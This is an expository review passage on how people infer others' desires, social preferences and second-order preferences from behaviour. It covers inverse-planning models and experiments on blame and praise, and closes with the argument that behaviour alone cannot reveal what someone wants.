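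In *No signatures of first-person biases in Theory of Mind judgments about thinking*, Berke, Sterling and colleagues showed 300 participants videos of a character called Alex solving puzzles, each of which involved sliding cars around a grid to let a red car out. In each video, Alex paused for between 12.5 and 52.5 seconds, said "Got it!" and gave the solution. Participants judged how much of the pause Alex had spent daydreaming. All but six said they had tried to solve at least some of the puzzles themselves, which could have biased them, since a fast solver might expect Alex to be fast too. But how quickly participants solved other puzzles had almost no correlation with how much daydreaming they attributed to Alex (0.02 in the simplest analysis). They seem to have used their own thinking to judge how hard a puzzle was, then allowed for the possibility that Alex was faster or slower.

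*Thinking about thinking through inverse reasoning* reports that this kind of model also predicted how people explained an agent's pauses in a maze. *People Reconstruct Others’ Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems* extends the model to people's judgements about what someone is thinking about, how fast she reasons, and whether she is recalling an answer or has become distracted.

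These experiments studied thinking and distraction, but their method suggests how an observer could look for conflict between wants. The observer would need to know how long the decision should take someone without such conflict. A contented smoker can decide whether to accept a cigarette with almost no thought, so if another smoker stares at the packet for ten seconds, something else is probably going on. She may be torn about smoking, or she may be trying to remember whether she has already had one and ought to offer one of her own.

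## How people judge how much others care about someone else

If a smoker offers someone one of her own cigarettes, an observer may conclude that she cares about him. But that depends on what she thinks he wants. If she knows he quit smoking last week, the offer looks thoughtless or even malicious.

A social preference is how much weight a person gives to the welfare of others. A simple way to write it is

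utility = own reward + w × the other person's reward

The weight w is how much a person cares about someone else's welfare relative to her own. When w is 0, she doesn't care what the other person gets. When it is 1, she cares about him as much as herself, and when it is negative, she would give something up to make him worse off. An observer can infer w by inverse planning, but must first work out what the other person wants, or at least what she thinks he wants.

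Suppose an office kitchen has one coffee and one tea left. Dana picks first and Omar gets the other. She prefers coffee, and both value their favourite drink at 3 and the other at 1. The observer thinks Dana's w is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and α is 1. If her w is 2 and she thinks Omar wants coffee, taking the tea is worth 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 to her, and taking the coffee is worth 3 + 2 × 1 = 5.

| What Dana thinks Omar wants | Chance she takes the tea if w = 0 | Chance she takes the tea if w = 2 | Probability that she cares, if she takes the tea | Probability that she cares, if she takes the coffee |
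| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee | 12% | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| Tea | 12% | 0.2% | 2% | 53% |
| She has no idea | 12% | 12% | 50% | 50% |

Taking the tea is strong evidence that Dana cares about Omar if she thinks he wants coffee, and strong evidence that she doesn't if she thinks he wants tea. If she has no idea which he wants, her choice isn't evidence either way, because his expected reward is 2 whichever drink she leaves. What he actually likes doesn't affect this judgment unless she knows it. If she leaves him the coffee because she mistakenly believes he loves it, her choice is still evidence that she cares, even though he doesn't much like coffee.

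### From particular people to principles

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, extend this idea to a whole society. In their model, the utility of person i is

U(i) = (1 − c) × R(i) + c × Σ w(i, j) × R(j)

R is a person's own welfare, w(i, j) is the weight that i gives to j, and c is how much of i's concern goes to other people. The sum runs over everyone else. This is called a recursive utility calculus because one person's utility depends on other people's.

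Nobody could learn a separate weight for every pair of people, so the model derives the weights from six principles: concern for oneself, one's kin, one's group, people one exchanges favours with, a wider cooperative community, and everyone. Suppose Dana puts 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on kin, 0.15 on her group and 0.05 on everyone. Then c is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Her brother is kin and belongs to her group, so his w is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5. A stranger from her group has a w of 0.2, and a stranger from outside it has a w of 0.05. After multiplying by c, her own welfare counts for 0.5, her brother's for 0.25 and the outsider's for 0.025. Someone who has worked out these weights can predict how Dana would treat a cousin without ever having seen the two together.

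A learner uses Bayes' rule and the softmax choice rule to infer the weights from people's choices. The inference is hierarchical, so the learner estimates each person's weights together with the group average they vary around. If she sees several members of a group favour their families, she will expect the same of a member she has hardly observed.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups. A simulated learner saw agents trade their own welfare against someone else's, or one person's welfare against another's. Like a child, the learner mostly saw its own family and group. With 500 to 2,000 observations, it quickly inferred how much weight these agents gave to different people's welfare, but it remained unsure about outsiders. Five hundred observations is only 25 per agent on average, and no two decisions were the same. The simulations show that a learner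 could solve this problem, but not that children solve it this way.

The learner also changes her own weights, in two ways. The first is external alignment, in which she moves them closer to the weights of people she values. A child attached only to her mother starts by copying her mother's values. If those include concern for the group, the child begins to value other members too, and then moves her own values towards theirs. This process mixes existing values but can't produce new ones.

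In internal alignment, a learner changes her principles to fit her feelings. Suppose Dana becomes close to one outsider, and her affection raises the weight she gives him from 0.05 to 1.05, while her principles still give him 0.05. She can narrow the gap by putting more weight on everyone, including every other outsider. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a homophobic father who discovers that his child is gay. He may come to care more about gay people in general, but he could also treat his child as an exception, or love the child less. Hatred can have the reverse effect. In the simulations, a learner with impartial values who came to hate one member of her own group ended up caring mainly about kin and people with whom she exchanged favours.

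Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call these two aims meta-values and describe them as preferences over moral theories. They are a kind of second-order preference, since the father wants to have values that agree with his feelings. But the researchers give the learner these aims. When she observes other people, she infers how much they care about different people, but not whether they want to care.

### Babies and puppets

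*The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues, 2013) tested whether babies take account of what a helper knows. Ninety ten-month-olds watched a lion puppet reach four times for the same toy, such as a duck. Doors then blocked the way to the duck and to a second toy, a flower. One elephant puppet opened the door to the duck, and another opened the door to the flower. Finally, the babies could reach for one of the elephants.

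| What happened before the doors appeared | Babies who chose the elephant that gave access to the first toy | Model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lion chose between two toys, and the elephants watched | 24 of 30 | About 75% |
| The lion chose between two toys, but the elephants were absent | 14 of 30 | 50% |
| The lion had only one toy to reach for, and the elephants watched | 14 of 30 | 50% |

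In the model, a helper's goal is whatever the lion's goal is. The observer has to infer what the lion prefers, then what the elephant could know about that preference, and then whether the elephant meant to help. A simpler model, in which everyone automatically knows what the lion wants, predicts about 75% in the second condition too.

These results look less secure than they did in 2013. They built on a 2007 experiment in which babies preferred a character who pushed a climber up a hill over one who pushed it down. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, argued that the babies were making simple associations, for instance between the helper and the climber's enjoyable bouncing at the top. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments suggesting that the babies' preference depended on whether the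 climber looked towards its goal.

Other researchers have struggled to find infants' preference for helpers over hinderers. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* reports two attempts to repeat a related experiment, in which 62.5% and 50% of babies chose the helper, compared with 75% in the original. For *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. The largest test, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), used the hill scenario in 37 laboratories. Its analysis covered 567 infants, including a comparison group that saw no social interaction. Infants in the social condition chose the helper 49% of the time.

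Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, found that babies looked more at consistent helpers than at consistent hinderers. But the babies didn't reliably tell the characters apart when one of them acted out of character one time in five. Woo and colleagues say that meta-analyses still support an overall preference for helpful characters, although one they cite dates from 2018, before the largest test. That test didn't use the doors, so it doesn't directly contradict the finding about what the elephants knew. Still, 30 babies per condition is a small sample for such a subtle difference, and the evidence about adults is much stronger.

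### What someone leaves for the next person

People often help their friends because they are friends, or because others are watching. In *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023) therefore studied what people leave behind when they choose something for themselves, which is less direct evidence.

In each of their four experiments, 40 adults read about someone taking snacks from a box and leaving the rest for another person. In the first, the box usually held two brownies and two cupcakes, and the chooser took two snacks. Participants knew what the chooser liked and what she thought the other person liked, and rated how much she valued her own preferences and the other person's. Participants concluded the following about a chooser who preferred brownies.

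| | She keeps one of each | She keeps both brownies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She doesn't know what the other person likes | She cares about the other person | She cares mostly about herself |
| She knows the other person prefers cupcakes | She doesn't care about the other person | She cares about both of them |

Psychologists call taking account of others in this way social mindfulness, and earlier studies found that people see leaving someone a choice as considerate. The bottom row suggests that this is true only in some cases. If the chooser knows that the other person wants cupcakes, leaving one of each is worse for both of them.

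The top row is harder to explain, because Dana's choice revealed nothing when she didn't know what Omar liked. Davis and colleagues had the same problem with an early version of their model and solved it by assuming that a second helping is worth less than the first. Suppose the recipient values one kind of treat at 3 and the other at 1, the chooser doesn't know which is which, and a second treat of the same kind is worth half as much as the first. One of each is worth 4 to the recipient. Two of the same are worth either 4.5 or 1.5, an average of 3, so a considerate chooser should leave one of each. If second helpings were as good as first ones, both options would be worth 4 on average.

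In the second experiment, the person made the choice for herself on a morning shift, and records of past purchases replaced statements about tastes. In the third, the chooser didn't know which colleague would come next, so participants judged her attitude to people in general. The table gives each model's correlation with participants' average ratings in these two experiments.

| Model | Known colleague, past purchases | Unknown colleague |
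| --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Second helpings are as good as first ones | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Only the chooser's sacrifice matters | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Only what the other person gets matters | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The full model's correlation in the first experiment was 0.89. The researchers picked the 25 purchase-history cases because the model made clear and varied predictions about them, which may have made its correlation higher than it would be for everyday cases.

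The fourth experiment reversed the inference by telling participants how much the chooser cared about the other person and asking them whether she knew his tastes and what she thought they were. In the kitchen example, suppose the observer knows that Dana's w is 2 and thinks all three of her possible beliefs about Omar are equally likely. If she takes the tea, the probability that she thinks he wants coffee rises from 33% to 88%. Participants reasoned similarly, and the model's correlation with their judgements was 0.91. They also expected caring people to be more likely to know what others like. Without that assumption, the model's correlation was only 0.56.

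None of the choosers in these experiments wished the other person harm, but a manipulative colleague might study Omar's tastes as carefully as a kind one would.

### Types or degrees

A person might sort others into generous and selfish types or track how generous each one is. Stanley and colleagues compared these possibilities by asking 83 people to predict the choices of four computer characters. One character valued both players' points equally, another valued only its own, a third wanted more for itself and less for the other player, and the last tried to lose points. The table gives each model's total error in predicting participants' responses.

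| How the model represents the observer | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Tracks two weights, one for the character's own points and one for the other player's | 5,811 |
| Sorts characters into a few types (best version) | About 8,470 |
| Never learns from what it sees | 10,684 |
| Uses only the most recent choice | 12,058 |
| Guesses at random | 13,272 |
| Sorts characters into good and evil | 14,640 |

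The good-and-evil model could do worse than guessing because this measure heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. The researchers tried more than 15,000 models with a few types, and none did nearly as well as the first model, even though the characters did come in four types. A coarser version of the first model, with only 25 combinations of weights, did about as well as the finer one, so its advantage seems to come from allowing many combinations rather than from precision. But participants saw each character make many clear choices, and Stanley and colleagues suggest that people may rely more on types when they have less evidence.

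In a second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing payoffs and predicting one another's choices. This experiment also separated concern for the other player from dislike of inequality. Someone who gives up a 4–1 split in their own favour for 3–3 could have either motive, but someone who picks 3–1 over 4–1 narrows the gap without helping the other player.

Most of the students cared somewhat about a stranger's payoff, but gave their own about nine times the weight. If Dana's w were one-ninth, she would leave Omar the coffee he wants 14% of the time, compared with 12% if she didn't care about him at all. An observer would need to see many choices to tell the difference. The students also disliked being ahead more than being behind, but the people predicting their choices expected the opposite at first.

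### Choosing in front of an audience

People also care about what others think of them. In *Action understanding with presentational goals*, Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg gave 100 US adults 16 stories about characters called Red, Green and Purple. Purple first learned which fruit Red and Green preferred. Red then chose a fruit before Green did, once while Purple was away and once while Purple watched. Participants judged how Red felt about Green, how much Red cared what Purple thought, and what Red wanted Purple to think.

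In one story, Red and Green both like apples. Red takes the apple when Purple is away, but leaves it for Green when Purple is watching. Participants concluded that Red wanted to look kind, and were less sure how Red really felt about Green. In another story, Red leaves the apple for Green when Purple is away, but takes it when Purple is watching. Participants thought Red liked Green but wanted to hide it.

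The model adds a third term to Red's own reward and Green's:

presentational utility = −δ × the gap between what Purple will believe and what Red wants Purple to believe

Here δ is how much Red cares about Purple's opinion. The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. To calculate it, Red has to predict what Purple will infer from each choice. When Purple is away, Red's choice can't change the gap, so the term has no effect.

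The model's estimates correlated at 0.88 with participants' judgements of how Red felt about Green, and at 0.96 with what they thought Red wanted Purple to believe. For how much Red cared about Purple's opinion, the correlation was only 0.52. After seeing the results, the researchers assumed that some participants took the question to be about looking kind and that others only checked whether Red's behaviour changed, which raised the correlation to 0.97. A statistical model that used only features of the stories predicted the average answers about as well, but was much worse at predicting how answers varied between participants.

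### Caring and wanting to care

All of these models infer first-order preferences, in this case preferences about other people's welfare or opinions. They don't infer whether the agent wants to care. A man may wish he didn't still care about a former partner who treated him badly, and a woman who feels nothing for her lonely neighbour may wish she did.

An observer could easily mistake a presentational goal for a second-order preference. Suppose Red takes the apple in private but leaves it for Green in public. Red may only want to look kind, or may want to be kind but find the apple harder to resist when nobody else is there. Both explanations predict the same two choices.

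Internal alignment suggests one way to tell them apart. If people come to care about a group by becoming attached to someone in it, then a person who wants to care more about her new neighbours has a reason to get to know them, much as the smoker has a reason to pay for a course to remove her craving. But she might visit them just because she enjoys company or wants to seem friendly. Her visits would be better evidence that she wants to care more if she found the neighbours dull at first, told nobody about the visits, and kept going.

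The other person may also have second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want. Suppose a smoker asks her husband to buy her cigarettes, and he refuses because he knows she wishes she didn't want them. An observer who considers only her desire for a cigarette will conclude that he doesn't care much about her. An observer who also knows about her wish may think the refusal was kind.

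## How blame and praise depend on what the agent wanted to want

What someone wants to want can also affect how others judge her behaviour. Suppose a smoker shouts at her husband on her third day without cigarettes. He will probably forgive her more easily if he thinks she hates her temper than if he thinks she is proud of it.

People often judge a crime of passion less harshly than the same crime committed calmly, usually explaining that a furious person has less control. If control were all that mattered, they should also give less credit for a good deed that someone couldn't help doing. Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey tested this prediction in *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise* (2003). They suspected that whether people give less credit depends on the agent's second-order preferences, or metadesires, which are desires about what to want.

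### Impulsive kindness and impulsive damage

In their first experiment, 189 Yale students each read three short stories about either good or bad acts. In one story, a man gave an elderly woman $50 to cover her grocery bill, and in another, a man walked out of a restaurant without paying his $50 bill. Some students read that the men had acted on well-reasoned beliefs, and others read that they had acted on an overwhelming urge such as sympathy or anger. The students' ratings gave a praise or blame score from 0 (neutral) to 4 (extreme).

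Students blamed impulsive wrongdoers less than deliberate ones, but praised impulsive and deliberate good deeds about equally. If the groups were similar in size, the reported averages and tests imply that acting on impulse reduced blame by about 0.8 of a point and praise by about 0.2, and the drop in praise could easily be due to chance. However, the good deeds also drew weaker reactions overall, so praise had less room to fall. The researchers therefore wrote more striking good deeds for their next experiment, such as a man called Jack giving a homeless man his only jacket in freezing weather.

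In that experiment, 47 students each read 12 new stories. Some of the stories about impulsive acts added that the person would rather not have had the impulse. Acting on impulse again reduced blame but had no clear effect on praise when the story left out this detail. When the story included it, impulse reduced both, and it reduced praise more than blame.

This is the paper's best evidence that second-order preferences affect moral judgement, because the researchers varied them directly. But the students may have given less praise for other reasons. Pizarro and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have taken the addition to mean that the person regretted the act. The students may also have given less praise because a man who wishes he felt less sympathy for homeless people seems rather cold. It would help to repeat the experiment with a man who rejects his generous impulses for a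 decent reason, such as his children needing the money.

In the third experiment, the stories gave no information about second-order preferences, and 37 students guessed them. For example, they rated how much each person wanted to have the impulse, from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral. The average was 6.8 for good acts and 4.8 for impulsive bad ones. After adjusting statistically for these guesses, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the effects of impulse on praise and on blame.

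Pizarro and colleagues conclude that people assume others reject their bad impulses. The ratings don't quite support this, because the 4.8 for the angry man is so close to the midpoint that, with 37 students, the difference could be chance. On average, the students seem to have been unsure whether he endorsed his anger, but they were much more confident that the kind man endorsed his kindness.

The moral judgements may also have caused the guesses. A student who wanted to excuse someone could have decided afterwards that the person must dislike his own temper. And one of the three questions asked how much the person really wanted to do what he did, which is closer to a first-order preference.

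### The same result from Bayes' rule

This pattern can appear even if observers don't think that most people reject their bad impulses, as long as they are more confident that people endorse their good impulses than their bad ones.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer thinks that 95% of people who give away a jacket endorse the urge to give, and 70% of people who smash a car window endorse the urge to smash it. Whatever the urge, people who endorse it act deliberately 60% of the time, while people who reject it act deliberately 10% of the time, and the rest of the time both act impulsively. The observer gives 3 points of praise or blame to someone who endorsed the urge and 1 point to someone who rejected it. When she isn't sure which is true, she averages the two scores, weighting each by its probability.

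| | Gives away his jacket | Smashes a window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior that he endorses the urge | 95% | 70% |
| Posterior if he acted deliberately | 99% | 93% |
| Posterior if he acted on impulse | 89% | 51% |
| Praise or blame if he acted deliberately | 2.98 | 2.87 |
| Praise or blame if he acted on impulse | 2.79 | 2.02 |

Acting on impulse reduces blame by 0.85 but praise by only 0.19. The impulsiveness is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the observer's priors differ. An observer who is 95% sure of something needs stronger evidence than an impulsive act to change her mind. If she learns that the person rejected the urge, praise and blame both fall to 1.

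If this explanation is right, impulsive kindness should receive less praise than deliberate kindness when the observer has no reason to expect the agent to endorse the urge. Suppose a notorious miser gives away his jacket, and the observer initially puts the probability that he endorses the urge at 30%. If he acted deliberately, that probability rises to 72% and he receives 2.44 points of praise, whereas if he acted on impulse, it falls to 16% and he receives 1.32.

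Siegel, Crockett and Dolan (2017), in *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences*, showed participants a series of choices by people who could earn money by giving a stranger painful electric shocks. Some would give an extra shock for about 40 pence, while others wanted about £2.43. Participants' praise and blame depended on the person's character as well as the consequences, and the consequences mattered more when the person's character seemed bad. But the experiment didn't test whether participants thought these people endorsed their greed.

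### A good true self

The observer in the example relies on a prior about what the other person endorses, but she might instead rely on what she herself thinks is good. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) proposes that people believe everyone has a "true self" that motivates them to behave well. If so, an impulse the observer approves of will seem to her to come from the other person's true self, even if that person would disagree.

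In one study, 54 students answered questions about a man called Jim. In one version, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn towards discrimination. In the other, he believes in discrimination but sometimes feels drawn towards equality. In both versions he sometimes acts on the feeling, but he wishes he could stop having it, so the story states his second-order preference outright.

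The students nevertheless treated the two versions differently. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree), their average rating was 4.4 for the claim that Jim really values equality and 6.6 for the claim that he really values discrimination. They were also more willing to say that his true self drew him towards equality. Newman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a man's feelings about homosexuality conflicted with his considered beliefs. Liberals tended to see his belief as part of his true self when it was favourable to gay people, while conservatives tended to do so when it was unfavourable.

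People seem to apply the same assumption to happiness and weakness of will. Newman and colleagues gave 161 adults stories about people who felt good almost every day and were highly satisfied with their lives. Participants thought the people who lived immorally were less happy than those who lived morally, and were more inclined to think that the immoral people felt differently deep down. Another 139 adults read about criminals who broke their resolutions. In one story, an assassin decides to quit but then kills someone for money. In another version, he decides to go on killing but gives up because it feels wrong. Participants were much more inclined to call a criminal weak-willed when he abandoned a good resolution than when he abandoned a bad one.

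Newman and colleagues also reran the experiment on praise and blame, asking about both metadesires and the true self. The table shows the average ratings.

| | Bad act, deliberate | Bad act, impulsive | Good act, deliberate | Good act, impulsive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blame or praise | 7.93 | 7.24 | 6.96 | 6.66 |
| Metadesire | 6.18 | 4.81 | 6.76 | 5.53 |
| True self | 7.11 | 6.11 | 7.18 | 7.14 |

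Impulse reduced blame by 0.69 and praise by 0.30. The difference between these reductions was in the direction Pizarro and colleagues had found, but was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

The metadesire ratings are a bigger problem for the original explanation. Impulse lowered them by nearly the same amount for bad acts (1.37) and good ones (1.23). If beliefs about metadesires explained why impulse reduces blame more than praise, impulse should have lowered the ratings much less for good acts. The true-self ratings did follow that pattern, falling by 1.00 for bad acts and by only 0.04 for good ones.

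But the idea of a true self can't easily explain why people gave less praise to those who rejected their own kind impulses. If observers saw a person's kindness as his true self, his wish to be rid of it shouldn't have reduced their praise so much. Perhaps people start from their own values and then adjust when they learn what someone wants to want. Responses to Jim's story suggest that they may not adjust enough, although the students were asked what he valued, not whether he deserved praise.

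The two explanations have different consequences for inferring second-order preferences. A prior that people endorse kindness is often reasonable, because most people do. But an observer who relies on her own values will make systematic mistakes about people who don't share them, and so would a machine that copied her. She might decide that a contented smoker secretly wants to quit, and take his denial of that wish as evidence that he has repressed it.

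### Quick decisions

Someone who acts on impulse usually acts quickly, and observers tend to take a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. They might therefore give impulsive kindness full praise because it looks wholehearted.

In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) told 119 people about two men who each found a wallet full of cash. Justin quickly decided what to do, while Nate deliberated for a long time. Participants thought Justin had the better character when both men handed in the wallets, and the worse character when both kept the money.

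In a second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, a struggling mother whose rich employer offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt her son. She suspects his interest in the boy is unsavoury. Students judged her more harshly if she accepted after three seconds than after three days. They judged her slightly better if she refused quickly, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. The students seem to have treated speed as a sign of certainty, and certainty as a sign of how far one motive outweighed the other.

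Speed could therefore explain why people don't praise kindness less when it is impulsive. But it would also make impulsive wrongdoing look worse, and Pizarro and colleagues found that people excuse it. People must distinguish between deciding quickly and losing control. In the wallet experiment, participants thought the quick decision was less emotional than the slow one. A man who smashes a window in a rage may seem overwhelmed, whereas a man who pockets a wallet without hesitating seems to have had no doubts.

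Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum found in *Moral character evaluation* that when people guess what someone was thinking during a quick decision, they consider whether the situation demanded speed.

### What praise is for

People may also examine good deeds less carefully because mistaken praise does little harm. In *A Theory of Moral Praise*, Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro argue that praise mainly helps people build relationships, whereas blame helps them decide whom to punish or avoid. Unfair blame can cause resentment, end a friendship or provoke retaliation, so people have more reason to check how much control someone had before blaming him than before praising him. The paper lists 22 publications that compare judgements of good and bad acts, and counts 20 as showing differences consistent with this account.

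Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro (2024), in *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required*, add that praise depends on how far an act goes beyond duty. They asked 150 US adults to name one act that was a duty and one that went beyond it, and to rate how much praise each deserved. The duties averaged 3.8 out of 7, and the acts beyond duty averaged 5.5. Giving away your only jacket goes beyond duty whether or not you thought about it first, so on this view there is little reason to praise it less when it is done on impulse.

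Pizarro and colleagues had considered a similar explanation in 2003, that people don't bother to examine good deeds. They replied that, if so, learning that someone rejected his kind impulse shouldn't have reduced the praise he received. People also look hard for selfish motives behind good deeds, and often give less credit when they find them.

The two explanations may both be partly right. If wrongly praising someone does little harm, people can assume that he endorses his kindness without checking. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could make mistaken praise more harmful, for example by asking participants to choose a guardian for their children. If people normally skip the check because mistaken praise does little harm, they should now give less credit for impulsive kindness. If they are confident that kind people endorse their kindness, the higher stakes should make little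 difference.

### Doing what you believe is wrong

Most of these stories are about unusual events. Schwartz and Inbar (2023), in *Is it good to feel bad about littering?*, studied ordinary misbehaviour such as littering, speeding and gossiping. In each case, the person misbehaving believed the behaviour was wrong, believed it wasn't, or had no stated belief about it. In their first two studies, 302 and 391 people each judged six cases. In the third, 1,092 people each judged one.

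All three studies produced the same pattern. Participants thought Kyle, who litters although he believes it is wrong, had a better character than a litterer whose beliefs they didn't know. They thought a litterer who saw nothing wrong with it had a worse character. Yet they also thought it was more wrong for Kyle to litter, probably because they expect people to keep to their own standards. The effects were small. In the second study, a person's belief that the act was wrong raised ratings of their character by 0.36 on a seven-point scale and ratings of the act's wrongness by 0.15.

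Participants also thought that someone like Kyle was more likely to wish he didn't litter, and this statistically explained his better character rating. But the questions were about wishing not to litter and feeling good about littering, not about wishing to lose the urge. Schwartz and Inbar point out that believing an act is wrong doesn't logically imply not wanting to do it, so participants were giving Kyle the benefit of the doubt.

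They gave less of it when they knew nothing about a person's beliefs. If observers automatically assumed that everyone rejects their own bad habits, telling them that Kyle disapproved of littering should have made little difference. This result fits the neutral rating of 4.8 for impulsive bad acts better than a strong belief that everyone is good deep down.

The third study also found that the person's beliefs mattered more for judgements of character when participants thought the act was seriously wrong. The beliefs mattered more for judgements of the act itself when participants thought it was fairly acceptable, perhaps because a person who believes an act is wrong breaks his own rule by doing it, even if nobody else objects.

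Disapproving of your own behaviour does little to reduce blame if you also condemn others for it. Schwartz and Inbar discuss earlier research on "honest hypocrites", who publicly condemn something while admitting that they do it. People judged them about as harshly as those who did the same thing but took no public position. Schwartz and Inbar suggest that honest hypocrites may gain credit for wanting to be better but lose it for condemning others.

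Blame for acting on an unwanted racial bias seems to depend partly on whether the person knows about it. Cameron, Payne and Knobe reported in 2010 that people held someone less responsible for discrimination when they learned that such biases are unconscious. They made less allowance when told instead that the biases are automatic and hard to control. Someone who acts on a bias she knows about may seem not to have tried hard enough, since she had a chance to reject it that an unaware person lacks.

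### When the mind counts for less

Recent research suggests that the weight people give to someone's state of mind varies a lot. Li, Xiao and Sun (*Which Matters More*, 2025) asked Chinese participants, mostly in their early twenties, to judge stories in which intentions and outcomes didn't always match. In one, a woman sprays insecticide and her neighbour may or may not be at home. The table shows how strongly participants' ratings of intention and outcome predicted their judgements.

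| Judgement | Weight of intention | Weight of outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blame, as a bystander | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Praise, as a bystander | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Blame, imagining oneself as the victim | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The weights depend partly on how much intentions and outcomes varied in the stories, so other stories might produce a smaller or larger difference between blame and praise. The last row comes from a separate experiment with two of the same stories, in which bystanders again gave more weight to intention (0.62) than to outcome (0.35). The owner of a smashed window may therefore care less than a bystander about whether the culprit hates his own temper.

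*Asymmetric morality* reports that when assigning blame, people distinguish more finely between thinking about an act, wanting to do it and intending to do it than they do when assigning praise.

Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) argue in their review, *Mental states*, that people consider a wrongdoer's mind when doing so is worth the effort and the social risk. Distracted people can still tell an accident from a deliberate act, but they condemn accidents more harshly. In a US study, strong political partisans who learned that a violation was accidental or had a good reason reduced their blame less if the violator was on the other side. If second-order preferences work the same way, "he wishes he weren't like that" will be a better excuse for a friend than for an opponent. This is still a guess, because the studies in the review are mainly about intentions.

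Researchers also disagree about whether intent matters equally for different types of wrong. Kupfer and colleagues say that intent counts equally in judgements of disgusting and harmful acts when experiments match the information about intent. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) repeated one of the experiments behind this view and found a small difference between types of wrong. It also found one in the original data when it used a statistical model suited to rating scales.

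### Children and inner conflict

Young children give less weight to a wrongdoer's state of mind. According to Kupfer and colleagues, three-year-olds often blame accidental and intentional harm equally. By four or five, children are less likely to call an accident naughty, but they still judge punishment by the outcome until about seven. This may reflect priorities more than ability, since young children can understand intentions and still think that people should be more careful.

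Children and adults judge inner conflict differently. In a 2016 paper, Starmans and Bloom compared someone who does the right thing easily with someone who has to overcome a desire to do wrong. Children aged three to eight thought the person without the bad desire was morally better, while adults preferred the one who had overcome it. When both people did wrong, children under six still preferred the one who felt no conflict, but older children and adults preferred the one who had struggled.

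Adults don't always admire a struggle. They thought worse of Nate for deliberating before he returned the wallet, and Schwartz and Inbar cite research in which people judged someone who resisted temptation more negatively than someone who was never tempted. The results may differ because a struggle can mean different things. Nate may have been undecided about whether to be honest, or he may have decided years ago to be honest and found it hard that afternoon. We can't tell which from the story, so an observer who admires only the second kind of struggle has to guess.

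## Why behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants

An observer could learn more about Nate by watching him find other wallets, but no number of wallets would be enough on its own to show whether he struggles to be honest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an observer who knew exactly what someone would do in every possible situation couldn't work out what that person wants without assuming something about how they make decisions.

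### Opposite preferences, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. The reward, R, is how much she values each act in each situation. The planner, p, is everything that turns those values into behaviour, including her skills, habits, biases and mistakes. Her behaviour is p(R), the result of applying the planner to the reward. An observer sees only the behaviour and wants to know R.

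Three very different women might light a cigarette every evening:

| What she values | How she decides |
| --- | --- |
| Smoking | She picks what she values most |
| Not smoking | She picks what she values least |
| Nothing in particular | She smokes whatever her values are |

Any behaviour is consistent with any reward, because for every behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is.

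The softmax rule has the same ambiguity, because it multiplies every utility by α. A woman who prefers smoking by one unit smokes on 73% of evenings if α is 1, and so does a woman who prefers abstaining by one unit if α is −1. Observers normally require α to be positive, but that is an assumption about how people plan, which they can't infer from behaviour alone.

Bayes' rule doesn't help either, because the observed behaviour is equally likely under each explanation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the explanations to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. A scientist can use either theory, but someone choosing between a lighter and a stop-smoking course as a friend's birthday present needs to know which explanation is right.

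### Why the simplest explanation is no better

It seems far-fetched that a woman would always pick what she values least, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to far-fetched ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether they could identify the right planner and reward by choosing the simplest explanation. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something.

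Any planner and reward that explain a person's behaviour also fully describe it, since running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. But some useless explanations are barely any longer. One uses a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour directly. Another gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that chooses whichever action gives the largest immediate reward. Under this second explanation, everyone is perfectly rational and does exactly what they want.

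An explanation that people would find sensible is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A sensible explanation would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. For the smoker, it would need to separate the cigarettes she enjoys from those she smokes out of habit or temptation.

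Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, putting a minus sign in front of both its planner and its reward would make it barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from the exact opposite.

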